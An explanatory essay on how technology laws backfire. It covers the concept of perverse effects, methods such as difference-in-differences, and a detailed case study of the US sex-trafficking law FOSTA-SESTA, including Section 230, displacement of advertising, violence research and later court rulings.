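# Unintended consequences of technology laws and what they imply for AI regulation

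## What it means for a law to backfire, and how one can tell

The unintended consequences of a law are the results its authors were not seeking. Every law has some, and most are unremarkable. They have drawn particular attention in technology policy because legislatures often respond to a new device or service with a harm-targeted law, one written to stop a single named harm done through a technology, such as sex trafficking advertised online or children's access to pornography. Some of these laws have injured the people they were meant to protect, or moved the harm to places where police could not see it. Others did not cause the disasters that critics predicted. Legislatures are now writing statutes for the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence, and the older technology laws are the closest thing they have to a record of how such statutes turn out.

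That record is harder to interpret than it looks, because people mean different things when they say a law "backfired" and make the claim far more often than they can support it.

### Four results that go by one name

Suppose a city has a problem with bicycle theft. The thieves sell through classified-advertising websites, so the council makes it an offence to sell a stolen bicycle online, and an offence for a website to carry the advertisement. A year later any of these might be true:

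- The law has failed. Thieves steal as many bicycles as before.
- The law has a side cost. Thefts are down, but honest sellers now spend an evening hunting for proof that they own a forty-pound bicycle.
- The law has worsened the harm. Thieves who can no longer sell whole bicycles strip them for parts, which fetch less, and steal more of them to earn the same money.
- The law has hurt the people it should protect. An owner spots her own stolen bicycle on a website and pays the thief to get it back, and the police charge her with handling stolen goods.

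Only the last two are perverse effects, the scholarly term for backfire. The claim that theft got worse concerns the total number of thefts, while the charge against the owner concerns one person and can be true even in a year when thefts fell by half. Some writers define the term more narrowly. The economist Albert Hirschman (1988), in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, reserved "perverse effect" for a policy that moves society in the opposite direction from the one intended, as distinct from policies that merely fall short or cost too much. The law professor Robert Hillman (2002), in *The Rhetoric of Legal Backfire*, used a slightly wider test that counts any result directly contrary to at least one of the law's aims.

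Hillman points out that when opponents object that a law is expensive, its supporters can reply that the benefits are worth the money. But when opponents say the law increases the harm it was meant to reduce, supporters can only dispute the facts.

Seat-belt laws show how easily a claim that a law achieved nothing can become a claim that it backfired. Drivers who feel safer may drive less carefully, and that causes some accidents. Hirschman thought it quite unlikely that this would cancel the benefit, but the economist Sam Peltzman, whose 1975 study made the argument famous, concluded that it roughly did. In popular retellings, seat-belt laws cause more deaths than they prevent, but the legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes in *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) that Peltzman found the laws futile, not perverse.

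### Unintended, unforeseen, unwanted

The founding paper on the subject is the sociologist Robert Merton's *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). Merton warned readers not to confuse "unanticipated" with "undesirable", and gave several reasons why people fail to foresee the results of their actions. They may lack knowledge, or make an error, typically by assuming that what worked last time will work again. They may want the immediate result so badly that they don't look past it, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", or hold a value that requires the act regardless of its consequences. Finally, a public prediction can change the behaviour it describes. Merton thought that Marx's forecast of ever poorer workers had helped to spur the labour movement that kept it from coming true. A public warning that a law will backfire might likewise keep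 it from backfiring, if the warning leads prosecutors to hold back.

A result is unintended if it was not part of the lawmakers' aim, unforeseen if they did not expect it, and unwanted if they would have avoided it given the choice. A legislature that bans a dangerous painkiller knows that some patients will suffer, so their pain is unintended and unwanted but not unforeseen. Adam Smith's merchants enrich their country while thinking only of themselves, which is unintended but welcome. Before Congress passed the US sex-trafficking law FOSTA-SESTA in 2018, sex workers warned that it would endanger them, and some groups that backed it wanted to end sex work altogether. Its effects on sex workers were therefore not unforeseen, and were only partly unwanted.

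Merton also noted that stated purposes are unreliable evidence, because people revise them afterwards. Whether a law backfired depends on whether the harm rose, not on what lawmakers intended. Intention and foresight matter more when choosing a remedy, because better research beforehand can help prevent surprises but not harm that lawmakers foresaw and accepted.

### The routes by which a law goes wrong

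Displacement happens when the targeted activity moves to another place, service or country instead of stopping, as when the thieves start selling their bicycles in the next town. Critics of American toxic-waste law said that requiring developers to clean up polluted land before using it led industry to build on untouched fields instead. Displacement does not always mean that a law has backfired. The law has partly worked if half the thieves give up because the next town is too far, but things may be worse than before if the thieves move to a market that the police cannot watch.

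Over-compliance happens when firms stop lawful activity as well as unlawful activity, because that is cheaper than finding out exactly what the law allows. Intermediaries, which are companies that carry or host what other people say or do, such as websites and payment firms, often respond this way. The website deletes its whole bicycle section because it earns only pennies from an honest advertisement and could be prosecuted over a dishonest one.

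A law has a chilling effect when people stop doing something lawful because they fear being sued or prosecuted. For example, a volunteer who runs an online register of stolen bicycles, with photographs, might shut it down in case a prosecutor mistakes it for a site that sells stolen bicycles.

Finally, a law can punish people it was not aimed at because its wording is too broad, as when a boy is taken to court for selling his late grandfather's bicycle without a receipt.

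How far any of this goes depends on what a prosecutor or plaintiff has to prove. The mental element of an offence is what the defendant must have known, intended or disregarded to be liable. If the law requires intent, the website's owner is liable only if she wants to help thieves sell. If it requires knowledge, she must know that the bicycle in the advertisement is stolen. If it requires recklessness, she must have seen a serious risk that the bicycle was stolen and carried the advertisement anyway. Under negligence, she is liable for harm she caused by failing to take the care a reasonable owner would have taken, even if she noticed nothing wrong. Under strict liability, she is liable for the harm she caused however careful she was. A safe harbour protects from liability anyone who meets stated conditions, such as removing an advertisement within a day of a complaint. A private right to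 sue lets injured people bring cases themselves, so the volume of litigation no longer depends on the restraint of public officials.

### Why the claim needs proof

Opponents of nearly every large reform have said it would backfire. Hirschman's *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991) traces this argument, which he calls perversity, through two centuries, from Edmund Burke's prediction in 1790 that the French Revolution's promise of liberty would end in oligarchy, through attacks on universal suffrage, to the claim that welfare creates poverty. He pairs it with two other arguments: futility (the reform will change nothing) and jeopardy (it will endanger some earlier achievement). Justin Driver, in *Reactionary Rhetoric and Liberal Legal Academia*, found mainstream critics making all three against the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. People on the left make these arguments too.

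Hirschman accepted that perverse effects occur but thought they were much rarer than people claim, for three reasons that one can check against cases. Many policies give people nothing to exploit. For example, nobody blinds himself to collect a disability pension. Where people do adjust their behavior, they usually cancel out only part of the benefit. Lawmakers also learn, so they have a good chance of noticing and correcting a policy's tendency to backfire, though Hirschman said this holds only as far as policy-making is repetitive and incremental. A legislature that passes one statute on an unfamiliar technology and leaves it unchanged for twenty years gets little of this protection.

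Hirschman had also investigated a false report of backfire. By most Colombian accounts, a 1936 land law meant to turn tenants into owners instead led landlords to evict them. After studying the historical record, he concluded that critics had unfairly maligned the law and that it had produced several useful results. Believing such reports can itself do harm. Critics of England's Poor Laws argued that relief made people poor, and in 1834 Parliament accepted their argument and restricted relief to workhouses grim enough to deter applicants. The change led to riots, prompted *Oliver Twist*, and discredited the perversity argument so thoroughly that it stayed out of respectable use for decades.

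Hillman reached a similar verdict on American law and advised lawmakers to be suspicious of claims of backfire. He qualified this by saying that real backfires are rarer than claimed "or at least unproven", and he found that the laws' defenders often had equally thin evidence. A critic's failure to prove that a law backfired therefore does not show that the law worked. Hillman himself suspected that the US embargo on Cuba had helped to keep Fidel Castro in power.

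A claim that a law will backfire is serious, rather than a reflex, if someone could test it. Sunstein, who accepts Hirschman's diagnosis, gives an example from pensions. Some employers enrol all staff automatically at a default contribution of 3 percent of pay. Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes argued that this can lower total saving, because people who would have chosen to contribute more stay at the default. If half the staff would have joined on their own at 8 percent and the rest not at all, enrolling everyone at 3 percent would cut contributions from 4 percent of payroll to 3 percent. Payroll records would show whether that happened. By contrast, when American officials proposed deducting child support directly from absent fathers' wages, someone circulated a long memorandum of conceivable bad reactions, from off-the-books work to new identities. Hirschman recalled the memorandum in The American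 Prospect and remarked that picturing such reactions "says, of course, very little about their likely incidence".

### How proof is possible

To judge whether a law raised or lowered a harm, researchers compare what happened with what would have happened without the law, which they call the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so they have to estimate it, usually with a method called difference-in-differences. They measure how much the harm changed over the same period in a place that did not pass the law, and use that as an estimate of how much it would have changed anyway in the place that did.

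| Bicycle thefts | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| City A (passed the law) | 1,000 | 1,100 | +100 |
| City B (no law) | 800 | 960 | +160 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −60 |

Thefts rose by 100 in City A, but they rose by 160 in City B. Had City A followed the same path as City B, it would have reached 1,160 thefts instead of 1,100, so the law prevented an estimated 60 thefts, even though an opponent could point to the increase in City A and say the law backfired. The two cities can start at different levels because the method compares changes.

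The best-known study of this kind tested one of the perverse effects on Hirschman's list, the claim that a minimum wage causes low-paid workers to lose their jobs. New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in April 1992, and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. David Card and Alan Krueger (1994) surveyed fast-food restaurants in both states before and after the increase. Average full-time-equivalent staffing rose from 20.44 to 21.03 in New Jersey and fell from 23.33 to 21.17 in Pennsylvania, a relative gain of 2.75 workers per restaurant in New Jersey rather than the loss that theory had predicted. Other economists later disputed the data.

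The estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the law, thefts in the two cities would have changed alike. It also depends on whether "alike" means by the same number or by the same percentage. If it means the same percentage, City A would have had 1,200 thefts without the law, and the law prevented 100. The guide *COVID-19 Policy Impact Evaluation* (2020) points out that nobody can judge whether the assumption is plausible from one measurement before and one after, which is all the bicycle table has. Researchers want several earlier years in which the two trends were parallel, though even those don't guarantee that the trends would have stayed parallel. A test on a few noisy years can also miss a real divergence. The review *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) therefore describes methods that allow some divergence, for instance by assuming that it was no larger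 after the law than at its worst before. Under that assumption, if the two cities had drifted apart by up to 50 thefts a year in the past, the law prevented between 10 and 110 thefts. If they had drifted apart by up to 70, the data could not rule out a small backfire.

Displacement biases the comparison in the law's favor. Suppose that 30 of City B's extra thefts were committed by thieves who had moved there from City A. Without the law, City B's thefts would have risen by 130, and City A's would have reached 1,130. The law therefore moved 30 thefts from City A to City B and prevented none, but it would appear from the table to have prevented 60.

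A national law leaves no unaffected city for comparison, so researchers turn to other countries, to groups the law affects less, or to a synthetic control, a weighted blend of several places chosen to match the affected place's earlier history. Sometimes no good comparison exists. Hillman tried to find out whether a 1994 New York law protecting people who lease cars had raised prices, as dealers always say such laws do. Other states had similar laws, which ruled out a clean comparison, and a before-and-after study could not separate the law's effect from the effects of inflation, changes in federal law and the shifting popularity of leasing. He interviewed dealers and finance companies instead, but got what he called self-serving opinions of doubtful reliability.

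### What surveys, anecdotes and arrest counts can show

Surveys of the people a law affects usually have that same weakness, and they seldom include a measurement from before the law. For decades the US Federal Communications Commission required broadcasters to air opposing views on controversial issues. In 1985 it concluded that this "fairness doctrine" made stations avoid controversy altogether, and two years later it stopped enforcing the rule. It had relied largely on an argument about incentives and on testimony from broadcasters, who disliked the rule. After the rule was gone, the president of NBC News said he could not think of a case in which it had inhibited the network. That is only one man's remark, but as Hillman observes, it carries some weight because it went against his side's interest.

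Anecdotes can show that a law has a perverse effect, but not how large the effect is. Opponents of the US Endangered Species Act told stories of landowners who cut down their trees so that no protected bird would settle in them. Some of these stories were surely true, but they could not show that the Act destroyed more animals than it saved. Jeffrey Rachlinski studied the question using plants, which the Act does not protect on private land but some states do. Plants on private land were generally at greater risk in the states without protection, the opposite of what we would expect if protection backfired. Because he compared states at a single time, other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

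Arrest counts depend on what the police do as well as what criminals do, so they can mislead even though they are official. If arrests for selling stolen bicycles double, there may be twice as many sellers, or twice as many officers checking advertisements. If arrests collapse, the trade may have ended or merely moved to a private chat group. A court file is better evidence than any regression that the state prosecuted someone the law should have protected, because it can prove that this happened. But it doesn't show how many others there were, or whether the law spared more people than it hurt.

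## The US sex-trafficking law FOSTA-SESTA

Critics of technology regulation often cite FOSTA-SESTA, a US law signed in April 2018 that targets websites that help sex traffickers advertise, as proof that such laws backfire. They have a case, but some of the damage they blame on the law happened before it was signed, and the main attempt to detect a later rise in violence found none. The law's effects depend on what websites were already liable for.

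### What websites answered for before 2018

Under federal law, sex trafficking means causing a child to sell sex, or causing an adult to do so by force, fraud or coercion. Prostitution between consenting adults is distinct from trafficking, and every state but Nevada bans it. Both are advertised in the same places. *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, cites Justice Department officials as saying that the advertisements rarely if ever reveal trafficking. A moderator looking at a photograph and a phone number usually cannot tell whether the woman pictured is selling sex by choice.

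The rule that protected websites is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, headed *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code. In 1991 a federal court in New York held that CompuServe, an early online service that did not review the forums it carried, was not responsible for a libel it had no reason to know about. In 1995 a New York state judge held that a rival, Prodigy, was responsible for a libel because it screened its message boards for offensive language and so had acted as a publisher. The rulings left companies that screened their boards at greater legal risk than those that did not, and Congress wrote Section 230 to solve this problem.

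Section 230 removed that penalty in two ways. First, nobody may treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of what someone else posts on it, so the service is not liable for leaving a post up. Second, the service is not liable for removing, in good faith, material it considers obscene, harassing or otherwise objectionable.

Courts apply the first protection by asking what the plaintiff thinks the company should have done. If the company could have done it only by monitoring or removing users' posts, it is immune. The protection does not cover material that the company wrote or helped create, or duties unrelated to publishing. In *Doe 1 v. Twitter, Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cited an earlier case in which the parents of a young man who died in a speeding car could sue Snapchat over a filter that displayed a user's speed, because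 Snapchat could have changed the filter without monitoring or removing anyone's posts.

Section 230 never protected anyone from federal criminal law. In 2014, federal prosecutors charged the owner of MyRedBook, a site for prostitution advertisements, and won what the Justice Department described as the first federal conviction of a website operator for facilitating prostitution. Section 230 did block state prosecutions and lawsuits by victims. In 2016, for example, a federal appeals court in Boston rejected a suit by three young women whom traffickers had sold as minors through the classified-advertising site Backpage.

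By then Backpage dominated the market, with $135 million in revenue in 2015. A Senate investigation concluded in 2017 that it had knowingly hosted advertisements for trafficked people, including some submitted with the words "lolita" and "amber alert". That investigation and the Boston ruling prompted Congress to act.

### What Congress changed

FOSTA-SESTA takes its name from two bills, the House's Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act and the Senate's Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act, which Congress merged into the *Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act of 2017* (2018). The House passed it by 388 votes to 25 on 27 February 2018 and the Senate by 97 to 2 on 21 March, according to Ifrah Law's *Congress Passes the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking* (2018). The president signed it on 11 April.

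FOSTA-SESTA created a federal crime, section 2421A of the criminal code. Anyone who owns, manages or operates an online service with the intent to promote or facilitate the prostitution of another person faces up to ten years in prison. The maximum rises to 25 years if the operator facilitates the prostitution of five or more people, or acts in reckless disregard of the fact that the conduct contributed to sex trafficking. Defendants have a defence to the basic charge if they prove that prostitution was legal where the site was aimed. Neither the basic offence nor the five-person version requires that anyone was trafficked.

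The Act also defined "participation in a venture" in the existing trafficking statute, section 1591, which punishes people who knowingly benefit from participating in a venture that traffics. The phrase now means knowingly assisting, supporting or facilitating the trafficking. The heading of the section that added this definition refers to publishing information designed to facilitate trafficking. Supporters wanted the definition to cover more than recruiters and pimps.

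Finally, the Act opened three gaps in Section 230, which lie behind the last two rows below.

| Route | Who brings the case | What they must show about the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Section 2421A, basic | Federal prosecutors | Intent to promote or facilitate prostitution |
| Section 2421A, aggravated | Federal prosecutors; injured people can also sue | The same intent, plus five or more people or reckless disregard of a contribution to trafficking |
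| State criminal charges | State prosecutors | Conduct that would violate section 1591 or section 2421A |
| Civil claim under section 1595, the trafficking victims' right to sue | Victims | Conduct by the operator that violates section 1591 |

The gaps applied to past conduct as well as future conduct. The protection for removing material in good faith stayed in force.

### Remove everything or stop looking

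Under FOSTA-SESTA, moderating a website can create evidence against the company that runs it. Suppose a site has a personals section where most advertisements come from people who want a date, some from people who sell sex, and a handful from traffickers, whose advertisements look much like the rest. The owner hires moderators, who delete the trafficking advertisements they recognise but miss some. Nobody can successfully sue her for deleting an honest advertisement, because the law left that protection in place. But the company's records may now show that an employee looked at a trafficker's advertisement, noticed the phrase "new in town", and left it up. A victim who has to prove knowledge, or a prosecutor who has to prove intent, will ask for those records first.

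One of the owner's two cheaper options is to delete the whole section. If it earns $100,000 a year and costs $60,000 to moderate, her profit is $40,000. If a prosecution or major lawsuit would cost her $20 million whether or not she won, keeping the section is profitable only if the chance of such a case is below one in 500 a year. She cannot measure a chance that small, especially under a new statute. If the section earns nothing, any risk is a reason to close it.

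A website operator can also stop reading the advertisements. The trafficking statute requires that she knowingly took part, and an operator who never reads the advertisements seldom knows about the trafficking. The word "reckless" in section 2421A does little to prevent this, because it matters only after the prosecutor has proved that she intended to promote prostitution. A general forum or a dating site can use ignorance as a defense, but a site set up to sell sex advertisements cannot, because its purpose is obvious from its business.

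Careful moderation is therefore the most expensive choice, and it also produces evidence against the company. Supporters of the Act could argue, probably correctly, that a moderator who removes what she finds is hardly assisting traffickers and that no sensible prosecutor would charge her. But the owner of a small site who relies on that argument risks her company, because the Act contains no safe harbour for a site that moderates with reasonable care and still misses something.

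Closures are easy to document. On 23 March 2018, two days after the Senate vote and before the bill was law, Craigslist shut its American personals section, telling visitors that it could not take the risk without jeopardising all its other services. This removed many sex advertisements, but also ordinary requests for company. There is less evidence for the prediction that sites would stop checking what users post, because a site that stops has no reason to announce it. The evidence is mostly the incentive to stop and the way courts later treated companies that had checked.

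### The warnings

On the day of the House vote, the Justice Department wrote to the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee that it supported the bill's aim but objected to two parts. It said the new definition of participation would make prosecutors prove additional elements at trial in every trafficking case, including those not about websites. It also said that punishing conduct from before the law's enactment would raise a serious constitutional concern. Congress passed the bill without changing either part.

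Sex workers warned that the bill would make them less safe, because they used the internet to check clients before meeting them and to warn one another about dangerous ones. Kate D'Adamo, who had organised sex workers in New York, wrote on Twitter that it would undermine almost everything she told people about staying alive: screening, references from other workers, and lists of "bad dates". Economists had already offered some support for this concern in *Would Shutting Down Backpage Reduce Violence Against Women?* (2017), a guest post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog. The post used a study of Craigslist to argue that action against such sites might increase the violence associated with commercial sex.

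### Where the advertisements went

Federal agents seized Backpage on 6 April 2018, five days before the president signed the Act. They acted under older laws, on charges of money laundering and facilitating prostitution, and could have done so without the Act. The timing has confused debate about the Act ever since. Craigslist's decision and the closures of a few smaller sites, such as CityVibe, in the days after the vote were responses to the Act, but the loss of Backpage, the largest site, was not. GAO concluded that it could not trace changes in the market to one event or the other.

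GAO reported that many operators then moved their servers, hosting and domain registrations abroad, mostly to Europe and to countries where prostitution is legal. No site took Backpage's place nationally. Buyers drifted towards "hobby boards", where customers review the people they have paid, and towards "sugar dating" sites, partly because advertising sites had filled up with scams. The head of childsafe.ai, a company that monitors the trade, told GAO that the new operators might not be able to attract or afford staff to screen advertisements, as Backpage had done.

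The FBI's ability to identify and locate trafficking victims and perpetrators also fell significantly after the takedown of Backpage, according to a 2019 bureau document. Agents knew the site well, and it generally responded to legal requests for information. Operators of foreign sites may not reply at all, and a formal request through a foreign government can take months or years. These are officials' impressions, not measurements, but they carry some weight because they reflect badly on the Justice Department, which closed Backpage and includes the FBI. They are evidence against the seizure, and only indirectly against the Act.

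*Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, by Zeng, Smith and Danaher, provides the best measurement of the market. The closures took effect everywhere at once, so no American city could serve as an untouched comparison. The paper instead uses a variant of difference-in-differences that compares cities by how many sex advertisements they had on Backpage and Craigslist before the closures. Across 153 cities with more than 100,000 people, the average was about 5,400 a month per 100,000 residents, with a range from about 430 to more than 37,000. If the closures mattered, cities with more advertisements per resident should have changed more.

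For each advertisement that disappeared from the two sites, an average of 0.405 new ones appeared on other sites over the following months. The figure rose to 0.73 by the seventh month. More than three-quarters of the increase went to sites outside the United States. Some sites moved to escape American law. Doublelist changed its registration from an American address to one in Paris in March 2018, and Tryst moved to the United Kingdom that August. Customers followed easily. Searches for phrases like "Backpage alternative site" jumped in late April, and the replacements looked and worked much like the originals.

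This is very clear evidence of displacement, because the heavily and lightly affected cities followed the same trend before the closures and diverged immediately afterwards. It shows that two closures, one of them caused by the Act, moved most of an advertising market abroad within seven months. It does not show a full recovery, since 0.73 is less than one.

### Did violence rise?

The same study found no statistically detectable change in any of four harms. It used monthly police data and, for trafficking, a database that combines police records with reports from charities and the press. The central estimates were a 2.5 percent fall in trafficking cases, a 5.7 percent rise in prostitution arrests, a 1.6 percent fall in female homicides and a 2 percent rise in reported rapes.

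Zeng and colleagues call these results precise, but they are fairly precise only for rape, not for homicide. Murders are rare, and the study's published margins of error allow for anything from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of at least a fifth. The margin for trafficking is wider still, and the researchers acknowledge that the trafficking count is a limited measure of how much trafficking there is. The data also end nine months after the closures. Because the study compares cities where Backpage was heavily used with cities where it was lightly used, it would miss any effect that was the same in both, such as if sex workers all over the country stopped sharing lists of dangerous clients because they feared the new law.

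So the finding does not refute the prediction of more violence, which rested mainly on evidence from the years when these sites arrived. Craigslist opened its "erotic services" section in different cities at different times between 2002 and 2010. In *Did Craigslist's Erotic Services Reduce Female Homicide and Rape?*, Cunningham, DeAngelo and Tripp (2024) compared cities that had the section with cities that did not have it yet, and estimated that it cut female homicides by 12 to 18 percent and reported rapes by 7 to 9 percent. They suggest that the section let women work indoors instead of on the street, screen clients, and find suitable ones more efficiently.

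An early draft, *Craigslist's Effect on Violence Against Women* (Cunningham, DeAngelo and Tripp, 2017), gives more detail on the design. It notes that Craigslist added the section without publicity, and that trends in rape and homicide had been similar beforehand in the cities that got it early and those that got it late. The section had no effect on murders of men, which counts against a general fall in violence as the explanation. The economists also collected 344,561 customer reviews of sex workers from a review site. Reviews rose by 43 percent after the section opened, and more of the women reviewed worked for themselves rather than through agencies.

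The strongest published criticism is *Do Prostitution Advertisements Reduce Violence Against Women?* (Feifer, Raphael and Yagci Sokat, 2019), which examined the economists' drafts. The critics argued that the economists had not ruled out other causes of the falling murder rate, had no reliable count of murdered sex workers, had only guessed at the mechanism, and had treated murder as a stand-in for all violence. They also doubted that the internet of 2002 to 2009 was a guide to that of 2018. They did not check the statistics. The first objection is weaker than it sounds, because another cause would have had to appear in each city at about the same time as the Craigslist section. The objection about counting is harder to answer.

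The 2017 draft cites estimates of 23 full-time prostitutes for every 100,000 people and 204 murders at work a year for every 100,000 prostitutes, which imply about 0.05 such murders a year per 100,000 residents. In those years, a little over one woman or girl per 100,000 residents died by homicide annually in the United States. Even if Craigslist had prevented every one of those murders at work, female homicides would have fallen by only about 4 percent, a third of the smallest effect in the 2024 paper, 12 percent. The true share is surely higher, because many women sell sex part-time and police often don't record that a murder victim did. But for female homicides to fall by 12 percent, the share would have to be at least three times as high and Craigslist would have had to prevent nearly all of the killings. The estimate has also changed between versions, from 17.4 percent in 2017 to 10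 percent in a 2019 draft and 12 to 18 percent in the published paper. It seems reasonable to trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

Tjaden and Makin (2024), in *Negotiated Safety?*, found a similar pattern for Backpage. In 120 metropolitan and smaller urban areas from 2004 to 2018, greater interest in the site was associated with lower rates of female homicide. This evidence is weaker because the study uses a regression on interest in Backpage and could not compare areas where the site opened at different times. Interest in a website can rise and fall for reasons that also affect crime.

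The removal of a site may appear to cause no deaths, even if its arrival saved lives, because the imprecise result for 2018 conceals an increase. Another possibility is that closing a site does not simply reverse the effect of opening one. Many women's alternative was the street when Craigslist opened its section, but by the time it closed its personals they could use another website, and those who had learned to check a client's references still knew how. If so, the law did little measurable harm largely because it failed to close the market, which is little comfort to its supporters. This explanation also complicates the case made by critics, who tend to argue both that the advertisements simply moved and that losing them put women in danger. Both claims can be true, either of different women or of the same woman at different times.

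### What sex workers reported

Two widely cited surveys cover effects that homicide and rape statistics don't capture, such as lost income and women accepting clients they would previously have turned away. COYOTE-RI, a sex workers' rights group in Rhode Island, surveyed more than 200 sex workers in the spring of 2018, and a majority reported taking on clients they considered less safe. Hacking//Hustling, a collective of sex workers and their allies, published *Erased* in 2020, based on answers from 98 people it reached online and 38 who worked on the street. Of the online group, 72 percent reported greater economic instability and about a third reported more violence from clients.

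Both groups campaigned against the law and recruited largely through their own networks, which favours people who are politically active, connected and still working. Trafficking victims under someone's control and people who had left the trade, whether in distress or relief, were unlikely to answer. Neither survey measured the same people before April 2018, so the results depend on respondents' memories and their beliefs about what caused the change. The surveys establish that some American sex workers lost income or suffered violence, but not what share did. Respondents also described the harm that earlier warnings had predicted, which was that sex workers would lose the means to choose between clients. The short-term drop in advertisements that Zeng and colleagues measured fits this account, since someone who loses her clients in April cannot wait until October for the market to recover.

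In 2019 and 2022, senators including Elizabeth Warren, Bernie Sanders and Ron Wyden proposed a bill to make the health department study the law's effects on sex workers. Neither version became law.

### What happened in court

Prosecutors have rarely charged the new crime. From 2014 to 2020 the Justice Department brought at least 11 criminal cases against people who controlled sites of this kind, mostly with racketeering and money-laundering charges. By March 2021 it had charged the aggravated form of section 2421A once. It had charged the basic form in an earlier case, United States v. Palms, but the judge acquitted the defendant on that count. Officials told GAO that they had seldom used section 2421A because it was new, it did not cover conduct before April 2018, and the older statutes worked well. Section 2421A also lets victims sue, but only one person had done so, and the court had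 dismissed the case.

The single aggravated case concerned CityXGuide, a site that users described as taking over where Backpage had left off. NBC DFW reported that its owner, Wilhan Martono, faced 28 counts, one under the new law and the rest for racketeering and money laundering. In 2021 he pleaded guilty to the new offence and to one racketeering conspiracy. He was sentenced to 97 months in prison and ordered to forfeit more than $15 million, according to the U.S. Secret Service (2022), which described the plea as the first under FOSTA. Prosecutors charged Backpage's executives only under older statutes. Three were convicted in 2023 and sentenced the next year to between five and ten years. Congress had ordered GAO to count cases under the new law only once, three years after enactment, so the official count ends in March 2021. The large cases since then do not suggest that prosecutors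 needed the new crime.

In June 2018 the Woodhull Freedom Foundation, a sexual-freedom charity, sued the government over FOSTA's breadth. Its co-plaintiffs were Human Rights Watch, the Internet Archive and two individuals, one of them a licensed massage therapist who could no longer advertise on Craigslist. The trial judge dismissed the case, ruling that none of them faced a real threat of prosecution. An appeals court in Washington revived it in 2020, and in July 2023, in Woodhull Freedom Foundation v. United States, the same court upheld the Act by reading it narrowly. It held that promoting or facilitating prostitution means roughly what aiding and abetting means elsewhere in criminal law, so Section 2421A does not cover general advocacy for legalisation or safety advice to sex workers.

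That reading would have reassured many website owners in March 2018, but it came more than five years later, after they had made their decisions, and Craigslist did not reopen its personals.

Courts also narrowed the part of the Act that let victims sue. In Does v. Reddit (2022), parents of children whose abuse images had appeared on the forum site Reddit alleged that the company had failed to remove such images after reports and had earned advertising money from the pages that carried them. The Ninth Circuit held that this was not enough. Congress had lifted immunity only where "the conduct underlying the claim" violated the criminal trafficking statute, so the plaintiffs had to show that Reddit itself had committed the crime. That statute applies only if a company knowingly benefits from knowingly taking part in trafficking, so ignoring the source of its revenue was not a crime under it.

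In the Twitter case, two boys, one of them 13, alleged that a trafficker posing as a classmate on Snapchat got nude pictures from them and blackmailed them into making more. A video later spread on Twitter and around their school. One boy reported it and sent identification to prove his age. Twitter replied that it had reviewed the posts and found no violation of its policies. The posts drew more than 150,000 views, and Twitter took them down only after nine days, when the Department of Homeland Security prompted it to. The court had to accept these allegations as true at that stage.

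In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit accepted that Twitter knew the video was CSAM after reviewing it, but rejected the boys' trafficking claim. The judges held that leaving known CSAM online is not the "affirmative conduct" needed to assist, support or facilitate trafficking, and that advertising revenue from the whole site does not tie a company to one crime. The claim failed under the definition of participation that Congress had added in 2018. The Justice Department had warned that this definition would make trafficking cases harder for prosecutors to prove, and here it had the same effect on a civil claim. The court also rejected claims that Twitter should have blocked reported posts during review and stopped its search tool from responding to traffickers' hashtags, since both would require it to act as a publisher.

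Two claims survived. One is that Twitter made CSAM too hard to report, for instance by offering no way to report private messages. The other is that it broke a federal duty to notify the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the national clearinghouse for these reports, as soon as reasonably possible after gaining "actual knowledge" of CSAM. The judges stressed that this duty did not require Twitter to search its platform, or even to review the reports it received. Goldman's *The Ninth Circuit Finds Two New Ways to Undermine Section 230* criticized the ruling as an erosion of Section 230 immunity. The Supreme Court declined to review the ruling on 18 May 2026 in *John Doe v. X Corp.* (2026), and the two claims went back to the trial court.

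Those claims give companies conflicting incentives. The reporting claim gives them a reason to build a better complaints system. The notification claim applies only to a company that knows, and the proof that Twitter knew was its own message saying it had looked. The boy would have had a weaker case if Twitter had left his complaint unopened. Seven years after FOSTA-SESTA, a general-purpose website in the western states still has a legal reason to look less carefully, mostly because of the knowledge requirement in an older reporting law.

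### Unintended, wanted or too weak

The most common view among the law's critics is that Congress meant to target traffickers and harmed sex workers by accident. Warren used the phrase "unintended consequences" when she announced the bill to study them. Kendra Albert, a technology lawyer, thinks this view is nonsense, because the law makes it a crime to run a site with the intent to facilitate prostitution whether or not anyone was trafficked. The text supports Albert's reading, and the Act's preamble also identifies sites that "promote and facilitate prostitution" as a problem, along with trafficking. Albert concedes that the harm could plausibly have been an accident if Congress had passed only the Senate's bill, because the new crime came from the House's.

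Albert's argument is weaker as an account of how the law worked in practice. Albert cites the CityXGuide plea as proof that the government can use the Act without proving trafficking. But the count Martono pleaded guilty to included reckless disregard of trafficking, even though prosecutors did not charge him with trafficking itself. Lawmakers could also want fewer prostitution websites without wanting any woman to lose her list of dangerous clients. At most, Albert's argument shows that Congress chose to suppress advertising for consensual sex, had fair warning of the harm to people who relied on it, and accepted that harm. Nobody seems to have wanted the police to lose sight of traffickers, or trafficking victims to lose in court, so those results fit the ordinary meaning of a mistake.

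Some of the law's own campaigners argue that it was too weak. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), which represents the boys in the Twitter case, writes in *Lessons Learned from FOSTA-SESTA* that the Act has not accomplished what it set out to do. It knew of only one company that a victim had successfully sued under the Act, the software firm Salesforce, for its dealings with Backpage. NCOSE blames the phrase "conduct underlying the claim", which it says technology lobbyists secured on the pretext of setting a single national definition of trafficking and then used in court to demand proof of a crime. To sue a website, a victim must show that it actually knew it was profiting from trafficking, whereas she can sue a hotel that should have known.

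NCOSE is right about the asymmetry, and the court record supports its complaint that victims have gained little. But the law still harmed smaller sites, and a section of Craigslist that was not worth defending in court, while the large companies that could afford to litigate won. The statute could frighten website owners in 2018 because they didn't know how courts would interpret it, even though the courts' later rulings left it too weak to help plaintiffs in 2025.

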